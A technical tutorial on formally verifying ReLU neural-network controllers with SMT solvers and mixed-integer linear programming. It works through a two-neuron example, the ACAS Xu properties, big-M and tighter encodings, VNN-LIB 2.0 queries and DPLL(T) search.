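# Formal verification of neural-network controllers with SMT solvers and mixed-integer linear programming

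## Neural controllers and the questions a verifier answers

A controller is a function that maps the measured state of a system to a command. It may convert a satellite's attitude error into a wheel torque, or the position and speed of a plane near an aircraft into an instruction to turn. In a neural controller, this function is a trained neural network. Formal verification of a neural controller means proving mathematically that it gives no bad command anywhere in a stated range of states, or finding a state where it does. The range usually contains infinitely many states, so the proof must cover them all at once by reasoning about the network's weights. Two kinds of general-purpose software can do this reasoning exactly for a common class of networks: SMT solvers, which grew out of mathematical logic, and solvers for mixed-integer linear programming, which grew out of operations research.

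The physical system being controlled is called the plant. In discrete time, the equation $x' = f(x, u)$ describes the plant, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the command and $x'$ is the state one step later. Replacing $u$ with the controller's output $u(x)$ gives the closed loop, $x' = f(x, u(x))$, in which the plant and controller act on each other. Questions about the controller alone are simpler than questions about the closed loop, so they come first.

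### Why engineers use networks as controllers

One reason is speed. Model predictive control (MPC) chooses each command by solving an optimisation problem: find the sequence of commands over the next $N$ steps that keeps the predicted states and commands within their limits at the lowest cost. The controller applies the first command of the sequence, measures the new state and solves the problem again. For a linear plant with quadratic costs, Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, write the problem as

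$$\min_{x,u}\; x_N^\top P x_N + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left( x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k,\; x_k \in \mathcal{X},\; u_k \in \mathcal{U},$$

with $x_0$ fixed at the present state. The matrices $P$, $Q$ and $R$ set the price of being away from the target and of using the actuators, and $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ are the permitted states and commands.

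All of this must finish within one control interval, which has traditionally confined MPC to small systems, simplified models or slow processes. In the linear case, engineers can solve the problem in advance for every state. The solution is a piecewise affine function of the state, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension of the system and the horizon $N$. A network trained on solved examples can represent many such pieces with few parameters. For low-dimensional linear plants, fewer than 100 neurons typically suffice.

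How much time this saves depends on the problem. *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) describes a small self-balancing unicycle robot whose MPC problem takes several hundred milliseconds to solve on a desktop processor. A network trained on 3.5 million solved states computes the command on board in under 300 microseconds. For a powered wrench, *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) reports that exact MPC consistently overran the one-millisecond control cycle, while the network ran in real time. The saving was smaller in *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026), where a voltage controller with ten hidden neurons took 5.3 microseconds and the original took 7.2.

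Standard MPC schemes come with theorems about stability and about respecting the constraints, but a network that approximates MPC for speed does not automatically inherit them. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) presents a remedy that does not require verifying the finished network. It treats the difference between the MPC command and the network's command as a bounded disturbance and designs the MPC to tolerate it. It also derives conditions on the training data and on the steepness of the MPC law and the network that keep the difference within the bound. The approach needs large offline datasets and an existing MPC law to imitate.

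Reinforcement learning offers no such law, so the network learns by trial and error in a simulator, guided by a reward. Engineers use it where classical controllers take long to design or perform badly when the model is uncertain. In *LeLaR* (2025), Djebko, Baumann and colleagues trained an attitude controller for a 4.2-kilogram satellite entirely in simulation and then flew it. Once a second, the network turned sensor readings, including the attitude error and wheel speeds, into torque commands for three reaction wheels. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), the network came within one degree on every axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's existing controller did so in three of seven. The comparison is weak because nobody had tuned the existing controller for high performance. Djebko and colleagues also added a monitor,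 called a Safety Cage, that switches the network off when telemetry leaves preset limits. Such a monitor is useful because networks tend to do well between their training examples and fail beyond them.

### What simulation leaves open

Seven successful trials are evidence about only seven trajectories. Engineers can get more evidence by running more simulations and choosing them carefully. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that search a simulator for failures instead of sampling it blindly. These methods can find real failures, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds none shows only that the states it visited were safe.

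Sheer numbers do not close the gap. The training set-up for the satellite controller has 39 inputs, and a grid with only ten values for each would have $10^{39}$ points. Even with a single input, a few neurons are enough to hide a fault between neighbouring test points. The function

$$\frac{h}{\delta}\,\bigl[\max(0, x-c) - 2\max(0, x-c-\delta) + \max(0, x-c-2\delta)\bigr]$$

needs three neurons. It is zero everywhere except on an interval of width $2\delta$, where it rises to a spike of height $h$, and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. Training seldom produces anything so neat, but nothing in the architecture forbids it. When Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, looked at a collision-avoidance system that earlier certification work had tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, they judged the number insufficient for the same reason: the networks are continuous functions,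 and the encounters are isolated points.

### The network as a formula

What makes proof possible is that a network is an explicit formula. A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Write $a^{(0)} = x$ for the input. Each hidden layer $l = 1, \dots, L-1$ computes

$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad a^{(l)} = \max\bigl(0, z^{(l)}\bigr),$$

and the last layer outputs $u(x) = W^{(L)} a^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}$. Training fixes the weight matrices $W^{(l)}$ and the bias vectors $b^{(l)}$. Each entry of $z^{(l)}$ is the pre-activation of one neuron, the weighted sum that enters its activation function. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. A neuron with a positive pre-activation is on, and one with a negative pre-activation is off.

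When the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, each layer is an affine function (linear plus a constant), and so is the whole network. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise affine, with one piece for each on/off pattern that some input can produce.

A controller with two hidden neurons shows the patchwork in full:

$$u(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x+1) + \text{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Its input is a single number, the state $x$. The pre-activations are $x+1$ and $x-1$, the output weights are $-1$ and $1$, and the output bias is $1$. Three patterns occur:

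| State | ReLU(x+1) | ReLU(x−1) | Command u(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x + 1 | 0 | −x |
| x ≥ 1 | x + 1 | x − 1 | −1 |

The command $u$ opposes the state $x$ and saturates at $1$ and $-1$, like the force of a motor with limited strength. The plant's next state is $x' = 1.2x + u$. Without a controller, the state grows by a fifth at every step, so the system is unstable.

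### From a property to a query

A property of a controller consists of an input region and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. If the motor's amplifier trips at a command of 1.1, the property is that $u(x) < 1.1$ for every $x$ in $[-2, 2]$.

Solvers search for a solution, so verification tools pass them the negation of the property. The verification query here is whether some $x$ in $[-2, 2]$ satisfies $u(x) \ge 1.1$. If such an $x$ exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the $x$ is a counterexample, a state in which the controller violates the property. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property is proved, so UNSAT is the desired result.

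For the two-neuron controller, the query can be answered by hand from the table. The command reaches its maximum of 1 for every $x$ from $-2$ to $-1$, so it never reaches the threshold of 1.1 and the query is unsatisfiable. If the threshold were 0.9, the query would be satisfiable, with $x = -2$ as one of many counterexamples.

Verification tools share a standard language for such queries, VNN-LIB, to which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, have given a formal syntax and semantics. The network stays in a separate file, so that the tool can work on the same model that engineers deploy. In the older and simpler version 1.0 of the language, the query above takes two lines, with `X0` for the input and `Y0` for the output:

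```
(assert (and (<= -2.0 X0) (<= X0 2.0)))
(assert (<= 1.1 Y0))
```

A verifier can also return "unknown", either because it ran out of time or because its method is too coarse to settle the question. For example, a verifier might bound each neuron separately. For $x$ in $[-2, 2]$, $\text{ReLU}(x+1)$ lies between 0 and 3 and $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ between 0 and 1, so $u(x)$ lies between $1 - 3 + 0 = -2$ and $1 - 0 + 1 = 2$. These bounds are correct, but the upper bound of 2 is above the threshold of 1.1, so they don't prove that $u(x)$ stays below it. The upper bound is loose because it combines an output of 0 from the first neuron with an output of 1 from the second, which no single $x$ can produce. The same calculation would be a valid proof for a threshold of 2.5.

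### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. The interval calculation is sound but incomplete. A program that answers "unknown" to every query is also sound and incomplete, so soundness alone does not make a verifier useful. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, as both sound and complete for ReLU networks. PyRAT computes bounds that always enclose the true outputs and, with enough time, reaches a definite verdict on these networks. On a hard query, however, a complete verifier may take longer than its user can wait.

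A counterexample is easier to check than a verdict of "proved", because anyone can run the network on it. A "proved" verdict has to be taken on trust unless the tool also supplies a proof that a separate program can check. Wrong verdicts are serious enough that the field's annual contest deducts 150 points for each one, while a correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a valid counterexample. This rule cannot expose a false proof if no tool finds the counterexample, so the 2026 contest included networks with planted counterexamples that standard search methods have difficulty finding.

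Incomplete tools are still useful. SuperSimple, an entry in the same contest, first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, a refined form of the interval calculation above. If both attempts fail, it returns "unknown", and the query needs an exact method. SuperSimple is meant to show how many queries can be settled without one.

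### Linear programming, SMT and MILP

Linear programming maximises or minimises a linear function of real variables under linear equations and inequalities. It includes finding any point that meets the constraints, which the simplex method does very efficiently in practice. Within one on/off pattern, a query about a ReLU network is a linear program if its region and output condition are linear too. For instance, with the first neuron on and the second off, the worked query reduces to maximising $-x$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The maximum is 1, at $x = -1$, so this pattern contains no counterexample. The difficulty is that the number of patterns can double with every added neuron.

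A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether some assignment of values makes a formula true, where the formula joins elementary statements with "and", "or" and "not". The elementary statements, or atoms, belong to a theory, which for ReLU networks is linear arithmetic over the real numbers. An example is the formula "($x \le -1$ or $x \ge 1$) and $u \ge 1.1$", together with the equations of the network. A Boolean engine picks one side of the "or", say $x \le -1$, and a theory solver checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together. If they cannot, the engine tries the other side. If every choice fails, the formula is unsatisfiable. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, is an SMT solver with the ReLU added as a new kind of atom.

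Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) treats the search over the same patterns as an optimisation problem. It is linear programming with some variables restricted to integers, and a variable that may only be 0 or 1 can record whether a neuron is off or on. As Sosnin and Tsay note, this encoding represents a ReLU network exactly, so off-the-shelf solvers can find true optima over it. Most of them use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and discards each part whose bound shows that it needs no further search. An SMT solver gives a yes or no, whereas a MILP solver can return the largest command. For the worked controller that is 1, so the margin below the amplifier's limit is 0.1. However, the solver may spend time finding an optimum when a yes or no would have been enough. A user can avoid this by stating the threshold as a constraint and asking only for a feasible point.

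### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a new airborne collision-avoidance system. It advises an aircraft how to turn when another comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory. Katz and colleagues recount that a prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. The prototype used networks to save memory as well as to gain speed.

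Seven quantities describe an encounter. Each network takes five of them as inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to one's own aircraft, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), select one of 45 networks. Each network has 300 hidden ReLU neurons in six layers and five outputs, one score for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

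Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties of these networks. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards one's own aircraft. The input region defines this case as an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. Property 5 requires the network to advise "strong right" when an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left.

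Properties 3 and 5 lead to queries with different logical structures. A counterexample to property 3 is an input in the region for which the "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four, so four inequalities must hold together. Property 5 fails if any one of the four other advisories scores no higher than "strong right", so its query joins four inequalities with "or", and a proof must rule out each one.

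Both properties concern a single decision by a single network. Showing that a sequence of such decisions keeps the aircraft apart requires analysing the closed loop. The properties are still convenient tests for a verifier because the networks are small, the properties mean something to a pilot, and the difficulty varies widely. In the 2026 competition, checking the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network took 186 queries. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each query.

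## Writing a ReLU network as exact constraints

Solvers accept equations and inequalities, so a network has to be written in that form. Each pre-activation $z$ is a weighted sum, so a linear equation already defines it. Only the activation $a = \max(0, z)$ needs translating. It has two linear pieces, and the translation has to express the choice between them.

### The logical encoding

For an SMT solver, $a = \text{ReLU}(z)$ becomes

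$$(z \ge 0 \,\land\, a = z) \;\lor\; (z \le 0 \,\land\, a = 0).$$

The two sides overlap at $z = 0$, which is harmless because both give $a = 0$ there. The formula uses only the neuron's own variables. For the two-neuron controller, the query to check whether the command can reach 1.1 on $[-2, 2]$ is the conjunction of two such disjunctions, one with $z_1 = x + 1$ and one with $z_2 = x - 1$, and the constraints $-2 \le x \le 2$ and $1 - a_1 + a_2 \ge 1.1$.

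This encoding is easy to write but hard for a general-purpose solver to solve. With $n$ neurons, the Boolean engine may have to try $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive cases, and Katz and colleagues observed that this happens in practice. Their solver, Reluplex, therefore splits a ReLU atom into its two cases only when necessary.

### The mixed-integer encoding

A MILP solver has no "or". It needs a binary variable $d$, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and it needs neuron bounds: numbers $l$ and $u$ such that $l \le z \le u$ for every input in the region. (The letter $u$ alone is a bound here; the controller's command is always $u(x)$.) For a neuron with $l < 0 < u$, the encoding is

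$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,d, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1-d), \qquad d \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The four inequalities and the binary $d$ admit exactly the points on the graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$, as setting $d$ to each of its values shows. With $d = 0$, the third constraint is $a \le 0$, which together with $a \ge 0$ gives $a = 0$. The second then requires $z \le 0$, and the fourth reduces to $z \ge l$, which already holds. With $d = 1$, the fourth constraint is $a \le z$, which together with the second gives $a = z$. The first then requires $z \ge 0$, and the third reduces to $z \le u$, which already holds.

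The bounds must be correct, because a bound that is too narrow makes the verifier unsound. Suppose the second neuron of the worked controller had an upper bound of 0.5 when its pre-activation can reach 1. Then no value of $d_2$ would allow a state above $x = 1.5$, and the solver would miss any counterexample there. Bounds that are wider than necessary leave the encoding exact and only make it harder to solve.

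A stable neuron needs no binary variable. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always on and the equation $a = z$ replaces all four inequalities. If $u \le 0$, it is always off and $a = 0$. On the smaller region $[-2, 0.5]$, the second pre-activation $x - 1$ never exceeds $-0.5$, so that neuron drops out of the problem. The number of stable neurons depends on the network as well as the region. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, trained the same image classifier twice, the second time with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Over small regions around test images, 27.8 per cent of the ReLUs were stable without the penalty and 73.1 per cent with it.

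On the full region $[-2, 2]$, both neurons of the worked controller are unstable. Their bounds are $[-1, 3]$ and $[-3, 1]$, and the complete program for the largest command is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & 1 - a_1 + a_2 \\
\text{subject to}\quad & -2 \le x \le 2, \quad z_1 = x + 1, \quad z_2 = x - 1, \\
& a_1 \ge 0, \quad a_1 \ge z_1, \quad a_1 \le 3d_1, \quad a_1 \le z_1 + (1 - d_1), \\
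& a_2 \ge 0, \quad a_2 \ge z_2, \quad a_2 \le d_2, \quad a_2 \le z_2 + 3(1 - d_2), \\
& d_1, d_2 \in \{0, 1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Three of the four settings of the two binaries reproduce the three pieces of the controller. The fourth, with only the second neuron on, requires both $x \le -1$ and $x \ge 1$, so it is infeasible. The maximum is 1.

Larger networks are encoded in the same way. An ACAS Xu network, with its 300 ReLUs, needs at most 300 binaries and 1,200 of these inequalities. Dutta, Jha and colleagues prove in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* that the resulting program is always feasible and bounded. In exact arithmetic, running the network on the solver's $x$ produces the reported maximum, though actual solvers work to small tolerances. In *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, Karg and Lucia (2020)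 use the same kind of program to check actuator limits. A controller may have several commands and several linear limits on them, so they solve one program per limit. If no maximum exceeds its limit, the controller stays within all of them throughout the region.

Both papers replace $l$ and $u$ with a single large constant $M$ for the whole network, which is why the encoding is called "big-M". $M$ must exceed every neuron's largest output and the magnitude of its most negative pre-activation, or it cuts off valid states just as a wrong bound does. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) instead gives each neuron its own $l$ and $u$. Both encodings have the same solutions, but they produce different problems when the solver ignores the integer restriction, which is normally its first step.

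### The triangle relaxation

If $d$ can take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve. The constraints still allow every true behaviour of the network, but they also allow some behaviours that the network cannot produce, so the maximum is at least as high as before. If this maximum is still below the threshold, the property is proved without any search over on/off patterns.

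How much extra room does a fractional $d$ give? The two upper limits on $a$ pull in opposite directions: $u\,d$ rises with $d$, while $z - l(1-d)$ falls, because $l$ is negative. The output $a$ can be largest where they meet:

$$u\,d = z - l(1-d) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = \frac{z - l}{u - l} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The right-hand side is the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. Together with $a \ge 0$ and $a \ge z$, it encloses a triangle whose two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU. This triangle is the smallest convex region in the plane of $z$ and $a$ that contains the graph. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used these three inequalities to approximate a whole network inside a solver, and Tjeng and colleagues note that relaxing the binary variable in their encoding gives the same relaxation.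 The triangle is tallest at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0 and the relaxation allows values up to $-ul/(u-l)$. This height is 0.75 for both neurons of the worked controller.

Maximising the command $1 - a_1 + a_2$ in the relaxed program means taking the smallest feasible $a_1$ and the largest feasible $a_2$. The smallest $a_1$ is its true value, $\max(0, x+1)$, and the largest $a_2$ is on the sloping line, $(x+2)/4$. The objective is therefore $1 + (x+2)/4$ for $x \le -1$, which rises with $x$, and $-x + (x+2)/4$ for $x \ge -1$, which falls. Its maximum is 1.25 at $x = -1$, where the second neuron is actually off but the relaxation allows it to output 0.25.

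Interval arithmetic gave 2 for the same question. The relaxation does better because a single $x$ has to serve both neurons.

This advantage disappears when the bounds are too loose. Setting $l = -100$ and $u = 100$ for both neurons is valid, but the line above the second neuron becomes $a_2 \le (x + 99)/2$, which allows 49 at $x = -1$. The relaxed maximum is then 50, much worse than the bound from interval arithmetic, although the exact maximum is still 1. Even a sensible common constant loosens the relaxation. With $M = 3$, the smallest valid value for this controller, the line is $(x+2)/2$ and the relaxed maximum is 1.5.

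| Method | Upper bound on the command | Proves u(x) < 1.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation, bounds −100 and 100 | 50 | no |
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | no |
| Relaxation, common constant M = 3 | 1.5 | no |
| Relaxation, bounds [−1, 3] and [−3, 1] | 1.25 | no |
| Exact encoding, any correct bounds | 1 | yes |

The bounds $[-1, 3]$ and $[-3, 1]$ are easy to compute because interval arithmetic is exact in the first layer. Tight bounds take more computation in deeper layers. In this example, the relaxation gives a bound of 1.25 even with the best possible bounds on the neurons' inputs, so proving the limit of 1.1 requires the binary variables.

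### Maxima, absolute values and comparisons

Properties and networks contain other functions made of straight pieces, and the same technique covers them. Take $y = \max(x_1, \dots, x_m)$, where each $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. Tjeng and colleagues give each candidate a binary $d_i$ that marks it as the winner:

$$y \ge x_i, \qquad y \le x_i + (1 - d_i)(u_{\max,-i} - l_i), \qquad \sum_i d_i = 1,$$

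where $u_{\max,-i}$ is the largest upper bound among the other candidates. For the winner, the first two constraints give $y = x_i$. For a loser, the second has to permit any gap that can occur, and the widest is between $x_i$ at its lowest and another candidate at its highest. A candidate whose upper bound is no higher than some other candidate's lower bound can never be the sole winner, so it needs no binary at all. With two candidates, a ReLU does the job: $\max(p, q) = q + \text{ReLU}(p - q)$.

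An absolute value also takes one binary, since $|z| = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z) - z$. Keeping $|z|$ below a limit takes none, because it only requires the linear constraints that $z$ and $-z$ are both below that limit. The binary becomes necessary when $|z|$ has to be large, because the program must then distinguish positive $z$ from negative $z$. Sosnin and Tsay face this case when they search for the state at which a network's command differs most from the MPC command it imitates. If there is only one command, maximising the difference and its negative in two separate programs avoids the binary.

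Their problem also contains the MPC command, which they encode through the optimality conditions of the MPC problem. Most of these conditions are linear. The exceptions require that, for each limit on states or commands, either the solution is exactly at the limit or the limit has no influence on the solution. Big-M constants turn this either-or condition, too, into linear constraints with a binary variable.

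Comparing the outputs of a network may or may not need binaries, depending on the logic of the property. In the query for property 3 of ACAS Xu, all four score inequalities must hold together, so they go into the program as they stand. In the query for property 5, one of the four is enough. Writing $y_j$ for the score of advisory $j$ and $y_R$ for that of "strong right", a program can state this as

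$$y_j \le y_R + M_j(1 - e_j), \qquad \sum_j e_j = 1, \qquad e_j \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $M_j$ is an upper bound on $y_j - y_R$. The alternative is to solve four smaller programs, one per advisory, and stop at the first counterexample. Ehlers points to another way: build the property into the network as an extra output neuron that is non-negative exactly when the condition holds. For property 5, that neuron would compute the largest of the four differences $y_R - y_j$. The verifier then needs to handle only one kind of question, whatever the logic of the original.

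### Tighter formulations and their cost

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU as a function of its pre-activation $z$. But a neuron is a function of all its inputs, and combining them into $z$ loses information. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ for inputs between 0 and 1, so its pre-activation bounds are $-1.5$ and $0.5$. At the input $(1, 0)$ the pre-activation is $-0.5$ and the true output is 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to 0.25. The tightest convex relaxation over both inputs would be exact at $(1, 0)$, because that point is a corner of the input region and so cannot be an average of other points in it.

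The gap can grow without limit. For a neuron that sums $n$ inputs, each between $-1$ and $1$, the true output is 0 when half the inputs are $1$ and half are $-1$, but the relaxation allows $n/2$.

One remedy is the extended formulation, which splits the neuron's input vector into a part $x^0$ for the off case and a part $x^1$ for the on case:

$$x = x^0 + x^1, \qquad w \cdot x^0 + b(1-d) \le 0, \qquad a = w \cdot x^1 + b\,d \ge 0.$$

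Further constraints keep $x^0$ within $(1-d)$ times the input ranges and $x^1$ within $d$ times those ranges, so when $d = 1$, $x^0$ is zero and $x^1$ is the whole input. This relaxation is the tightest possible for a single neuron, but it requires a separate copy of the previous layer's variables for every neuron. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Up to the last hidden layer, big-M uses 305 continuous variables and the extended formulation uses 13,055.

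Anderson and colleagues obtain the same tightness without the copies. For each input $i$, let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the ends of its range at which $w_i x_i$ is smallest and largest. For every subset $I$ of the inputs, the following inequality is valid:

$$a \le \sum_{i \in I} w_i\bigl(x_i - p_i(1-d)\bigr) + \Bigl(b + \sum_{i \notin I} w_i q_i\Bigr) d.$$

The subset of all inputs gives $a \le z - l(1-d)$, and the empty subset gives $a \le u\,d$, so big-M contains two members of this family. The other members make the relaxation tighter than big-M's. In the example, the subset containing only $x_2$ gives $a \le x_2 - 0.5d$. Adding this to $a \le 0.5d$ cancels $d$ and leaves $a \le 0.5x_2$, which forces the output to 0 at $(1, 0)$.

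A neuron with 50 inputs has $2^{50}$ subsets, far too many to write down, so the solver starts with big-M and adds an inequality only when its current relaxed solution violates it. Each input contributes its term from either the first sum or the second, so the solver can find the most violated inequality quickly by choosing the smaller term for each input separately.

Anderson and colleagues compared the three approaches on 100 queries for each of their two image classifiers, which had 692 ReLUs. They stopped each run after 30 minutes. The average solving times (shifted geometric means, in seconds) were:

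| Formulation | Ordinary training | Training that favours zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 1,233 | 435 |
| Extended | 890 | 1,120 |
| Big-M with added inequalities | 174 | 9 |

On the first network, plain big-M failed to finish 79 of the 100 queries. The extended formulation was more reliable there but was the slowest of the three on the second network, where the many stable neurons helped big-M but not the extended formulation. Tightness alone therefore does not determine speed, because the solver solves a relaxation at every step of its search, and a larger relaxation takes longer.

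Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise between the big-M and extended formulations in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*. They divide a neuron's inputs into groups, replace each group with its weighted sum and apply the extended formulation to these few sums. The relaxation matches that of big-M when there is a single group and that of the full extended formulation when each input has its own group. Choosing a number of groups between these extremes lets the user trade size for tightness, but requires finding bounds for every group's sum. Sosnin and Tsay use this formulation for neural controllers.

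None of these refinements would improve the bound of 1.25 for the worked controller. Each neuron in that controller has one input, and big-M is already as tight as possible for a one-input neuron. The slack comes from relaxing two neurons separately when their outputs are linked, so a formulation that only tightens the relaxation of individual neurons cannot remove it.

### Stating queries in VNN-LIB 2.0

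Engineers rarely write these constraints by hand. They give a verifier the network, usually as a file in the exchange format ONNX, and a query in VNN-LIB, and the tool generates whichever encoding it uses. Version 1.0 of the language assumed one network with one input array and one output array, called `X` and `Y`. Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025, requires the query to declare its networks first. After a line with the version number, the query about the amplifier limit reads:

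```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.1))
```

The declaration gives each array a name, a number type and a shape. The type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, although the deployed network computes in floating point. With a type such as `float32`, the query is about the floating-point computation itself. Version 1.0 could not express this difference.

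It also could not refer to two networks, or to the same network twice. That rules out a natural question about a controller: does the command ever increase when the state increases? A counterexample is a pair of states, so the query needs two copies:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
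(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (< Y[0] W[0]))
```

For the worked controller, the query is unsatisfiable because the command never rises with $x$. Users of version 1.0 first had to merge the two copies into one network file. As Roy and colleagues point out, the verified file was then no longer the deployed one, and the solver could not reuse bounds from one copy for the other. The `equal-to` line makes that reuse possible, and `isomorphic-to` does the same for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a controller before and after retraining. Two copies can also represent successive control steps. Asserting that `V[0]` equals 1.2 times `X[0]` plus `Y[0]` makes the second state the plant's next state after the first.

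Version 2.0 also allows several input and output arrays per network and conditions on hidden neurons. It is less clear whether it extends the arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues say that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues describe the arithmetic operations as unchanged. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and solvers accepted incompatible variants of it, so the arithmetic it supported probably depended on the tool.

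Roy and colleagues wrote out the new version's formal rules in the proof assistant Agda to make sure the rules are consistent. ONNX does not formally define what a network file computes, so the standard lists what a network format must supply, including the function each network computes, and defines the meaning of queries relative to that.

A query can nest "and" and "or" freely, but a linear program accepts only a plain list of constraints. The Python package from VNN-LIB can rewrite a query as an "or" of such lists. A tool can then add each list to its encoding of the network and solve it separately. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the regular track came with a version 2.0 query. Tools handled most of these queries and fell back on version 1.0 when a query used a construct they did not support.

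## How SMT solvers search the on and off cases of the neurons

With the exact encoding, the solver must search over on/off patterns, and a network with $n$ unstable neurons has up to $2^n$ of them. An SMT solver tries to answer the query without visiting most of these patterns. It fixes each neuron as on or off, one at a time, and uses arithmetic to detect early when the choices so far cannot lead to a counterexample. It then records the reason so that the search does not repeat those choices.

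### DPLL(T)

Most SMT solvers follow a scheme called DPLL(T), which combines a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver with a theory, T, which here is linear arithmetic. DPLL is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose algorithm from the early 1960s decides whether a Boolean formula can be true.

The SAT solver works on clauses. A clause joins Boolean variables or their negations with "or", and all clauses must hold together. For a ReLU network, a variable $r_i$ is true when neuron $i$ is on and false when it is off. The search repeats four steps:

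1. **Decide.** The SAT solver picks a neuron without a state and sets it on or off.
2. **Propagate.** If every part of a clause but one is already false, the remaining part must be true, and the solver sets it. This is unit propagation.
3. **Check.** The arithmetic solver collects the linear constraints that belong to the chosen states, adds those of the query and tests whether any real numbers satisfy them all. It may also find that the choices force further neurons on or off, which is theory propagation.
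4. **Learn and backtrack.** If the constraints contradict each other, the solver adds a clause that forbids the responsible choices and undoes decisions until the new clause can hold.

The query is satisfiable if every neuron has a state and the arithmetic still has a solution. It is unsatisfiable if a contradiction remains and no decision is left to undo. In step 4, early versions of DPLL only backtracked. Researchers added conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) in the 1990s, and it is a large part of why SAT solvers can now handle very large formulas.

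### The worked query as a tree of cases

Can the two-neuron controller $u(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x+1) + \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ output 1.1 or more on $[-2, 2]$? Starting with neuron 1, the search produces this tree:

```
-2 <= x <= 2 and u(x) >= 1.1
|
+-- neuron 1 off: x <= -1, which forces neuron 2 off
|                 u(x) = 1                        contradiction
|
+-- neuron 1 on:  x >= -1
    |
    +-- neuron 2 off: x <= 1,  u(x) = -x <= 1     contradiction
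    |
    +-- neuron 2 on:  x >= 1,  u(x) = -1          contradiction
```

In the top branch, the only decision is "neuron 1 off". Theory propagation supplies the state of neuron 2, because $x \le -1$ makes its pre-activation $x - 1$ at most $-2$. The decision about neuron 1 is therefore solely to blame for the contradiction, and the solver learns the clause

$$r_1,$$

which states that neuron 1 is on in every counterexample. With only one part, the clause takes effect at once by unit propagation, and the solver never tries "neuron 1 off" again.

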